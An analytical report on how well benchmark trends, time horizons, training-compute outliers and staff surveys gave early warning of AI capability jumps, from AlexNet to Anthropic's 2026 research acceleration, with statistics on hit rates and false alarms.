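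For the time horizon, METR's table of January 2026 gave Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes. It put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Mythos Preview came 134 days after Opus 4.5, so the forecast is

320 × 2^(134 ÷ 89) ≈ 909 minutes, or about 15 hours

In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. The same correction would reduce the forecast to about 12 hours. The result of "at least 16 hours" is above both the original and the corrected forecast, but it is only a lower bound.

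AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, tasks would become only about a third longer in two months. By May, AISI had reported that newer models substantially exceeded the trend. This is the clearest departure in the table, because AISI published its estimate just weeks before those models appeared. A few months of results can't show whether cyber ability jumped once or began to grow faster.

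ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a best score of 0.50% at the test's launch in March, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 62.7% for Astra six weeks later. Measured in points, Astra was about three months ahead of the pace set between March and July. It was not ahead on the logistic scale that Ho and colleagues used for their capability index, where the best score rose by 1.1 units a month up to July and by 1.0 afterwards.

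The 62.7% also depends on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that included memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Only the lower figure is comparable with earlier results. Comparing 99.9% with the July score would more than double the apparent gain because of the change in harness.

### Why a general index can miss a jump in one field

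Suppose an index averages ten fields, each of which normally gains 15 points a year. If one field gains 45 points instead, a person who cares about that field would see three years of normal progress in one year, but the index would gain only 18 points. The three extra points would be hard to notice, since the 90% prediction interval for the ECI in September 2024 was about ±3.6 points.

According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the ECI combines 37 benchmarks. It gives each model a single number and, although the method is more complicated than averaging, a large improvement in a skill that few of the benchmarks test can similarly have little effect on the result. The index was therefore a fair guide to general progress in 2026 but a poor warning of gains in hacking ability. AISI's narrower series was better for warning of those gains and worse for tracking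 general progress.

The ECI trend also follows the best model from any company, so a developer that has fallen behind can improve very quickly for a while without raising the record.

### Eight months of progress in two, or none

That difference between one company and the whole industry explains much of the disagreement about Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, partly from internal benchmarks. When it announced the model, it reported how much its scores' growth had sped up, using two possible breakpoints. With the break at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28.

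An analysis on the forum LessWrong applied the larger factor to the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which gives 8.6 months of progress. But the slope of 67.4 depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Anthropic's chart shows scores of roughly 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, and a gain of eight points would have taken about six months at the old pace. Todd also describes the model as six months of progress in two months.

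The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, thought Mythos Preview was not far off trend. An estimate by the writer Ramez Naam supports this view. Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare the model with those of all developers, and got about 161. Epoch AI's line, extended from GPT-5, gives 160 for 7 April. Todd adds that 161 is probably slightly too high because Anthropic had tied its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

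Todd's first guess was that the two indices disagreed because Anthropic's contains more programming and agent tasks. A commenter replied that both charts use the same data from Anthropic. The main difference is then the baseline:

| | 5 February | 7 April | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry trend (Epoch AI's line from GPT-5) | 158 | 160 | about 2.5 |
| Anthropic's best model | 153 | 161 | 8 |

On these rough figures, Anthropic was about five points behind the industry trend in February and about level with it in April. Both readings could therefore be right, because the gain was a jump relative to Anthropic's own past but not relative to the frontier. The size of the gap is uncertain because the calculation assumes the two scales are interchangeable and uses scores read off a chart.

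The next evidence suggested that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on Anthropic's earlier trend. Todd thought the most likely explanations for the jump were chance, catching up, or an unusually large training run, none of which would make later progress faster. He suggested a large training run because Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use and might have been about five times larger.

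Todd also said in advance what would help settle the question, including whether the next one or two big releases were above the ECI trend and where Mythos Preview fell on METR's 80% time horizon. Astra was on the ECI trend, which is evidence against an industry-wide acceleration but doesn't show whether Anthropic had begun to move faster.

### When an indicator reaches its ceiling

METR's time horizon might have settled whether Mythos Preview was exceptional, at least for software work. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks long enough that the model fails many of them. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, the longest of which take a person about 30 hours.

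Todd used the usual relation between Anthropic's index and time horizons to estimate that Mythos Preview's horizon was around 40 hours. Going from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 40 hours would have required the horizon to double every 46 days, about twice the earlier pace. The trend forecast was 15 hours. A warning system needs to distinguish a small excess over the trend from a doubling of the pace, but METR's figure of "at least 16 hours" is compatible with either.

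An indicator stops working as an alarm before its readings reach the ceiling. For example, a rule might raise an alarm when a model's horizon is more than twice the forecast. Once the forecast passes eight hours, an alarm requires a reading above 16 hours, which METR's tasks can't reliably measure. Based on METR's January figures, the forecast passed eight hours in mid-January, almost three months before Mythos Preview. From then on, the absence of an alarm was not evidence that progress was normal.

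Signs of the problem appeared beforehand. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the first estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the upper limit of its uncertainty range was over 20 hours. METR thought that limit was probably noise caused by limited data. On 2 April, five days before Mythos Preview, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that METR's chart "might be obsolete soon". The warning about the indicator was correct, but it didn't predict a jump in AI capability.

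The 80% time horizon should take longer to reach the ceiling, because models achieve that success rate only on much shorter tasks. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, and Todd expected about six hours for Mythos Preview, well within the range of METR's tasks. A monitor could switch to the 80% horizon when the 50% figure becomes unreliable, though the two don't always move together. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

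By June the 50% horizon had become even harder to interpret. METR published three different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said that the figures were not robust. If an estimate depends heavily on how it is calculated, an alarm rule needs to specify the method as well as the threshold. Otherwise, an analyst can decide whether the alarm goes off by choosing which value to use.

Other monitors had the same difficulty. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate", and it lowered its confidence in its assessment as a result. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

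Comparing results with recorded forecasts can give a warning while scores are still well below a test's maximum. GPT-5.2 far exceeded the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 2026 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro when two-thirds of the hardest problems were still unsolved. This was an early sign that the panel's forecast was too low, although the set of problems was too small to show by how much.

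### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether Anthropic's progress had sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal benchmark scores, data on training and computation, surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

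Anthropic's index had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was now improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

The estimate depends more on the analyst's choices than the statistical interval suggests. Variations in method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, so progress on less well-defined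 work could be slower. But METR also points to signs that some growth rates have recently increased further, which would make 1.9 too low.

Much of the evidence was invisible to outsiders. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single step at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in its published documentation for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, whose training ended between July and October. These models also weaken the case that Mythos Preview was a one-off, since the faster pace continued after it.

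METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but it has no decisive evidence for that share and thinks other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about this attribution. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

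The result went against earlier expectations. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in compute. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. Given the lower end of METR's range, none of these forecasts is conclusively wrong, but all would have reassured a reader.

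### Surveys and merged code as leading indicators

Anthropic had other indicators of whether AI was speeding up its research. In February, staff estimated that Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive, and in April they estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. By October, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. These estimates would have given an early warning, because they were rising steeply well before METR confirmed a faster pace.

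Observers had good reasons to distrust self-reported productivity gains. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and asked for evidence that would be more of a leading indicator. Earlier METR research had shown that programmers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered a real fourfold gain very unlikely. Even a real one would speed up overall progress by much less, since researchers also need computation for their experiments. Todd, citing Greenblatt's estimate that labour productivity had actually risen by a factor of about 1.6, put the speedup in overall progress at a factor of about 1.2.

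Code output was another possible measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argued in July that standard economic models still imply that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that each line was as useful and concise as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

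METR still regards the surveys as very weak evidence. The surveys pointed in the right direction in 2026, but one success doesn't validate an indicator whose absolute level nobody believes. Calibrating a series that goes from 2 to 4 to 12 while measured progress roughly doubles would require several earlier episodes, and there are none.

Anthropic also had an alarm rule, an early warning threshold for AI accelerating its own research. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from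 the private version of the report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. When a reading is that close to the threshold, whether it triggers the alarm depends on who interprets it, which in this case was Anthropic itself.

### Provisional verdict, 20 November 2026

Neither model was a jump in general capability across the industry, and the ECI correctly showed none. Cybersecurity capability probably did jump in the spring. AISI's published trend gave no advance warning, but the jump could be detected by May, about a month after Mythos Preview, by comparing results with that trend.

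Anthropic's own progress probably sped up too, but it is uncertain by how much. The first public sign was the set of figures Anthropic published on 7 April, and METR published independent support almost seven months later. If the acceleration began with Opus 4.5, Anthropic's figures came about four and a half months after it started, and METR's report came about eleven months after.

This verdict could change soon. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). Scores for the unreleased models on tests Anthropic did not design would be more informative, because they could show whether the faster pace extends beyond the company's own index.

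## Training-compute outliers with and without jumps

Training compute is the only indicator with estimates for nearly the whole period, from before AlexNet to 2025. Time horizons start with GPT-2, and the ECI starts even later. The compute estimates therefore make it possible to test how often unusually large training runs coincided with capability jumps across this period.

### The trend OpenAI published in 2018

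In May 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, usually called "AI and Compute", estimated how much computation had gone into well-known AI results since 2012. It put the growth between those two systems at more than 300,000-fold. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes the original text, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. OpenAI later changed this to 3.4. If compute had doubled every 18 months, as in Moore's law, it would have grown only 12-fold.

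OpenAI estimated AlexNet's training compute in two ways. Multiplying the number of images, the passes through them and the operations per image gives about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. Calculating from hardware use, with two graphics cards running for five and a half days at a third of their top speed, gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. The two results are close, which shows how easy it is to estimate training compute when a paper describes its hardware.

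Read as a forecast, the trend did badly. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, put AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program of October 2017, at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 came 31 months later. Doubling every 3.5 months, the largest training run should by then have reached

1,860 × 2^(31.3 ÷ 3.5) ≈ 900,000 petaflop/s-days

GPT-3 took about 3,650, some 250 times less. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) found that training compute for the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with around ten times between 2015 and 2018. GPT-3 arrived during what looked like a severe slowdown, so anyone who judged the danger of a jump by OpenAI's trend would have been reassured in early 2020.

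### An outlier in logarithms

To test the indicator, one needs a rule for what counts as unusually large. Training compute varies so much between models that the comparison has to use logarithms:

Z = (log₁₀ C − m) ÷ s

C is the new model's training compute. The mean m and standard deviation s are calculated from the logarithms of training compute for notable models published in the two years before the new model. A model is an outlier if Z is above a stated threshold, such as 2.

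Epoch AI lists 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, and it dates that version to 1 October 2015. The logarithm is 20.580. The list has 26 models from the previous two years, with an average of 17.247 and a standard deviation of 1.624, so

Z = (20.580 − 17.247) ÷ 1.624 = 2.05

So this version of AlphaGo used about 2,000 times as much compute as a typical notable model of its time. The same calculation for seven other models gives these results.

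| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.55 | Jump |
| SNM-skip (language model) | December 2014 | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.25 | No comparable jump |
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | October 2015 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.05 | Jump |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | January 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1.97 | Jump |
| Google's translation system | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 2.02 | No comparable jump |
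| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.96 | Jump |
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1.69 | No comparable jump |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.82 | Basis of Minerva |

With a threshold of 2, the rule flags one version of AlphaGo and two models that brought no comparable jump, and it narrowly misses GPT-3. A threshold of 1.9 would flag GPT-3, but flagging AlexNet would require one of about 1.5, which every model in the table exceeds. The AlphaGo result is also fragile, because two small models in its comparison group came out exactly two years earlier. Starting the window one day later excludes them and reduces Z from 2.05 to 1.96, below the threshold.

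All the values are also somewhat too high, because the average of the last two years is roughly a year out of date. According to Epoch AI, training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Correcting for a year of that growth reduces AlphaGo's value from 2.05 to about 1.7, and none of the eight models then reaches 2.

### The large-scale trend of 2015

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected estimates of training compute for 123 notable systems. Compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and roughly every six months from 2010 to 2022. The paper also describes a separate group of very large models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, that used ten to a hundred times as much compute as others of their time. Compute within this group doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

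On this account, OpenAI found such fast growth because it combined the two groups. The same data could also show a single trend that slowed after 2017. Sevilla and colleagues prefer two trends, partly because companies had begun to spend far more on a few projects, but say they are not confident in the distinction.

Their rule for the large-scale group is a poor alarm rule, though they never offered it as one. They first decided by eye which models belonged, then looked for a threshold that would reproduce their choice and settled on Z ≥ 0.76. If the logarithms of training compute followed a bell curve, 22% of models would pass. In their data from 2016 onwards, 20 of 83 did. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 raises the number to 32 but changes the group's doubling time only from about 10 to 12 months. As they say, that difference is small for describing a trend, but a warning system would raise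 60% more alarms.

The comparison group used by Sevilla and colleagues also includes models published up to two years after the one being judged, so nobody could have calculated AlphaGo's value in 2016. The large-scale trend only became distinguishable once it included enough models, and Sevilla and colleagues described it more than six years after its first model was published.

Their data allow a fairer test of whether training compute gave early warning of AlexNet. A trend line fitted to the 19 systems up to 2009 has a doubling time of 21.3 months, and adding the seven systems from 2010 and 2011 shortens it only to 19.6 months. At the start of 2012, even someone who had all the estimates would therefore have seen almost no sign in this fit of the faster growth that is now clear from 2010 onwards.

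### Large runs that brought no comparable jump

SNM-skip has the highest value in the table. It came out ten months before the first AlphaGo and used about four-fifths as much compute, but people don't cite it as a surprise.

Google's 2016 translation system, which used more compute than any earlier model on Epoch AI's list, is harder to classify. A historian of machine translation might well call it a jump, but it did not startle people outside the field as AlphaGo had. Its place among the outliers also depends on a guess about its training compute. OpenAI calculated that the training run Google described took about 2.5 petaflop/s-days. The production system was trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data, but with one pass through it instead of ten, so OpenAI multiplied its figure by 32, roughly the geometric mean of the resulting range of 10 to 100. Without that factor, Z falls from 2.02 to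 1.2.

Megatron-Turing NLG 530B, a language model from Microsoft and Nvidia, is a clearer case. It used nearly three times as much compute as GPT-3. It scores 110 in the December 2025 edition of Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 111 for DeepMind's Chinchilla, which was released less than six months later and used a third less compute. The index is very imprecise for models of that age (the interval for Megatron-Turing runs from 94 to 127), so Chinchilla may not have been better, but nothing suggests that the larger training run gave Megatron-Turing a lead.

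Megatron-Turing could still count as a successful warning under a loose matching rule. It appeared eight and a half months before Minerva, so a rule that matches an alarm to any jump in the following year would pair it with the jump in mathematics, even though Google built Minerva from a different model.

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's largest chat model at the time. It scored 137 on the same edition of the index, about seven points above the latest GPT-4o and higher than any earlier non-reasoning model. The extra scale seems to have helped roughly as much as one would expect, but GPT-4.5 did not set a record, because o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier, scored 142.

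The most lopsided comparison is between Grok 4 and GPT-5, which came out a month apart in the summer of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵. By these estimates, Grok 4 used over seven times as much compute, but it scored 147 to GPT-5's 150. Both estimates are rough, and the one for Grok 4 depends partly on how literally one takes a slide from its launch. Their ratio could be off by a factor of seven, but even if the two models used equal compute, Grok 4 would not show a jump.

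### Jumps without a record run

Reasoning models are the best-documented failure in the other direction, where capabilities jumped without a record training run to trigger an alarm. OpenAI never disclosed o1's training compute, and Epoch AI gives no estimate, but o1 probably needed little more than the non-reasoning model it came from. DeepSeek-R1 is easier to check because DeepSeek published its methods. Epoch AI puts its total at 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 18% more than the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 and about a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4. R1 nevertheless scores 139 on the capabilities index, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

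AlexNet also partly belongs in this category. Epoch AI's list includes an image network from July 2012 that used 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than AlexNet used two months later. Sevilla and colleagues write that neural networks at least as large as AlexNet had existed since the early 2000s, and that researchers had trained such networks on graphics processors since about 2006.

New methods can take even less compute. The Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, first appeared in June 2017 in a model that used about 900 times less compute than Google's translation system of the year before. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* calculates that it beat an older translation method with 61 times less compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much compute it took to develop techniques that large open models now use. Its estimate for FlashAttention,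 which speeds up a central step in Transformers, is about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/34,000 of the compute used to train GPT-4. Anyone who watches only the largest training runs will miss such work, although it may determine what the next large run achieves.

Better methods also reduce the compute a task requires. OpenAI estimates that AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, reached the older program's level with an eighth of the compute. If an alarm is set at the amount of compute a task seems to require today, a more efficient method can accomplish the task before the alarm goes off.

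### Estimates that arrive late and change

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its description only after the developer publishes one. For AlexNet and GPT-3, the necessary details appeared in the papers that announced the results, so the longest possible lead time was zero. In practice, estimates often came much later. OpenAI's came more than five years after AlexNet, over two years after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, and seven months after AlphaGo Zero.

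Later revisions to compute estimates can be very large. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* described AlphaGo Zero and its sister program AlphaGo Master as the first models above 10²³ FLOP, with over ten times as much compute as any earlier model. Epoch AI's current list gives 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, about 250 times less than the figure Carey used. By that estimate, compute grew about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, rather than 300,000-fold, and GPT-3's training run was nearly 480 times the size of AlphaGo Zero's, rather than twice the size.

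The current figures still show fast growth before 2017, but it ends earlier. They imply a doubling every 3.5 months from AlexNet to Google's translation system, but the record rose by only a third over the next 19 months. By today's numbers, OpenAI published its trend in the middle of a pause. A backtest with the current list therefore describes a history that observers at the time could not have seen.

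The compute estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sorts its figures into those probably correct to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, with GPT-4 in the last group. An error of a factor of 31 is about 1.5 on the base-10 logarithmic scale. Given the spread in training compute among models of AlphaGo's time, it would raise or lower a Z value of 2 by about 0.9, which could make an unremarkable model look like an extreme outlier.

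Training compute is hardest to estimate for closed models. When a developer reveals almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores, based on how much compute models of known size needed to score as well. It did this for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. These estimates can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because a surprisingly capable model automatically gets a high estimate. Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such tests, and Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* marks which figures come from benchmarks.

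Leaving them out shrinks the record considerably. Epoch AI's copy of METR's time horizon results includes 12 closed models from 2025, but only three have a compute figure. For some of the others, Epoch AI says only that training very likely used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The frontier models of 2026 may never have public estimates good enough for an outlier test. METR needed internal data to rule out compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration.

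### Chips and data centres

If a model's own compute comes too late, a watcher might look at what developers buy or build before training begins.

Hardware purchases would have given no warning of AlexNet, which was trained on two graphics cards. Even someone who knew exactly when training started would have had less than a week's notice. AlphaGo required far more hardware, but Google already ran large data centres, and a company can move existing chips to a new project without buying more. OpenAI noted in 2018 that most neural network computation went into running finished models, so companies had large fleets of chips that they could switch to training.

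OpenAI also explained why it had not tracked the capacity of the biggest data centres. Researchers could spread one training run efficiently over only so many chips, so the compute used to train a single model differed greatly from the total a company owned. This limit has since loosened, but the two amounts can still differ, because a company with ten times the capacity might train a model ten times larger, run ten experiments at once, or serve ten times as many customers.

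GPT-3 is the most favourable of the early cases. Microsoft announced a large investment in OpenAI in July 2019, ten months before the GPT-3 paper, which was a public sign that OpenAI could soon afford much bigger models. Sevilla and colleagues cite a later report that the deal included $500 million of cloud computing credits, and an estimate that GPT-3 cost $4.6 million to train. The credits alone would have paid for more than 100 such runs, so the size of the deal was little help in predicting how large the next model would be.

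Reasoning models would again have gone undetected. DeepSeek trained R1's base model in 55 days with about 2,000 chips. A survey of chip sales or new buildings could hardly have distinguished that project from the many others of its size. Hardware spending rose throughout 2024, but it had been rising for years, so the increase couldn't have shown when a jump would occur.

### What compute can and can't say about timing

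The best argument for tracking compute is that it shows which models are not yet feasible. GPT-3 took about 660,000 times as much computation to train as AlexNet. On AlexNet's two GPUs, the training would have taken some 10,000 years, even with enough memory, so nobody could have trained GPT-3 in the winter of 2012. Growth in compute later made it possible, though expensive. The forecast that more compute would lower loss was also one of the few successful predictions made before any of these jumps.

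Predicting when a particular ability will become possible is much harder. Carey tried this for AI with human-level general ability. One of his milestones was the compute needed to simulate a human brain for the 18 years of a childhood. The median estimate was 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the 2018 trend would have reached by early 2022. PaLM, the largest known run of that spring, used about 29,000 petaflop/s-days. The estimates Carey collected ranged from 200 to 7 × 10¹³ petaflop/s-days, so the milestone could have already been passed or been far beyond what any government could afford. He presented it as very uncertain, and the range is too wide to set an alarm threshold.

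The same curve of compute growth fits opposite forecasts. OpenAI took the growth as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, objected that one could as easily read the data in the opposite direction. On that reading, if the progress since AlexNet had required 300,000 times more compute, then progress was very expensive and would slow down when budgets stopped growing.

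PaLM comes closest to a useful warning. Google announced it on 4 April 2022, and its estimated compute exceeded that of every earlier model on Epoch AI's list. Minerva, which Google built from PaLM, followed 87 days later. An alarm at each new compute record would have worked here, but on the same list it would also have gone off twice in the late summer of 2021, for AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1-Jumbo and Google's FLAN. Someone who heeded the April alarm would have known that Google had a very large language model, but not that models were about to improve at mathematics.

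## Hit rates, false alarms and statistical power

The table shows how four families of indicator performed on each episode. Each cell shows whether the indicator gave advance warning, then the lead time of its first detection, where 0 means the day of public disclosure. "Possible" means that a sign appeared early enough, but nobody is known to have set an alarm rule for it beforehand. For training compute, the alarm rule is a Z value of at least 2.

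| Episode | Scores on the task itself | Training compute | Broad index or time horizon | Research results, surveys and recorded forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | No; 0 for the level, −1 year for the pace | No; not detected | Did not exist | Possible, +101 days |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | No; 0 | No; −2 years at best, borderline | Did not exist | Possible, +13 months |
| GPT-3, 2020 | No; 0 | No; narrowly not detected | Did not exist | +4 months for lower loss, nothing for new abilities |
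| Mathematics, 2022 | No; 0 | No; not detected (possible with a rule on record runs, +87 days) | Did not exist | Possible, +93 days |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | No; 0 | No; not detected | Did not exist; in retrospect −3 months for the level, −7 at best for the pace | Possible, +5 weeks |
| Hacking ability, 2026 | No; −1 month | No public estimates | No; not detected | None known |
| Anthropic's own pace, 2025–26 (probable) | Not scored | No public estimates | No; −4½ months | Staff surveys, −2 to −3 months |

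Scores on the task did not predict any of the jumps, but most jumps showed up in the scores immediately. Changes in the rate of progress took months longer to show up.

The jumps had different precursors. New methods had appeared in print before AlexNet and AlphaGo. A record training run preceded Minerva, but reasoning models needed no such run. No single indicator would have covered all of these cases, so one hit rate for "AI indicators" combines quite different signals.

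The hit rate also depends on how strictly one counts. Excluding Anthropic's acceleration, whose size is uncertain, there were six jumps. No alarm rule fixed in advance preceded any of them, so the strict count is zero hits in six. A more generous count, which treats the possible forewarnings of AlexNet, AlphaGo, Minerva and reasoning models as hits, gives four in six. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from 0% to 46% on the strict count and from 22% to 96% on the generous one.

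### How little a perfect record proves

Even a perfect record would be weak evidence. Suppose an indicator had given an alarm before each of four jumps. If its true hit rate is p and the jumps are independent, the chance of n hits in a row is pⁿ. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so the lower bound is the value of p for which pⁿ = 0.025:

p = 0.025^(1/4) ≈ 0.40

An indicator that misses 60% of jumps still has about a 1 in 40 chance of catching four out of four. With four hits in four, the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for an indicator's hit rate is about 40%. It rises only to 54% with six hits in six, and to 69% with ten in ten.

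Showing with one-sided 95% confidence that the hit rate is above 90% takes 29 hits in a row, because 0.9ⁿ first falls below 0.05 at n = 29. At the rate of six jumps in fourteen years, collecting them would take almost seventy years.

The usual textbook interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), hides this problem because its margin of error is zero when the record is perfect (p = 1). Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a treatment has caused no serious harm so far, and *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns that the common approximate methods don't apply there. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a simple rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n. The 3 approximates −ln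 0.05 (2.996). The same rule applies to an indicator that has never missed, so 30 hits without a miss are consistent with a miss rate of up to about 10%. For four hits, the rule would give 75%, while the exact one-sided limit is 53%.

These calculations need assumptions that AI jumps don't satisfy. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, restricts the 3/n rule to independent events with a constant probability. GPT-3 and Minerva were not independent, since both depended on the returns to making language models larger. An indicator that warned of one would have been more likely to warn of the other. If four hits came from two pairs whose members always had the same outcome, there would be only two independent trials, and the lower bound would fall from 40% to 0.025^(1/2), or 16%.

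The probability of a hit also changes over time. Developers now seldom disclose training compute, so a compute indicator with a good record up to 2020 could have a much lower hit rate today.

### Why false alarms need a count of quiet periods

A hit rate by itself is easy to maximise, because a rule that raises an alarm every day never misses a jump. To judge a rule, one also has to know what it did when no jump followed. This requires dividing the whole history into periods and sorting them into four groups:

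| | A jump followed | No jump followed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A | B |
| No alarm | C | D |

The hit rate is A ÷ (A + C), and the false-alarm rate is B ÷ (B + D). The share of alarms that were true is A ÷ (A + B).

A list of famous jumps supplies only A and C. To fill in B and D, an analyst would have to apply the same rule to every period from 2012 to 2026, perhaps in half-years. That would give about 28 periods, with a jump in at most six. The cases contain a few entries for the right-hand column. The Epoch Capabilities Index gave no alarm in 2026, when general capability didn't jump, which belongs in D. The compute rule flagged SNM-skip in 2014 and Google's translation system in 2016, which belong in B. But a few entries that happened to be interesting can't give a false-alarm rate.

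Ho and colleagues simulated quiet periods because there were too few real ones. In a typical simulation, they generated 600 models spread over ten years and 30 benchmarks of rising difficulty. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores near 0% or 100%, which carry little information. In some of the simulations, progress sped up at a known date, and they tested whether their rule could detect the change from the benchmark scores alone.

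The rule takes two to three months to detect a doubling when noise is moderate and all models speed up. Noise affected this delay most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, as the rule detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a doubling.

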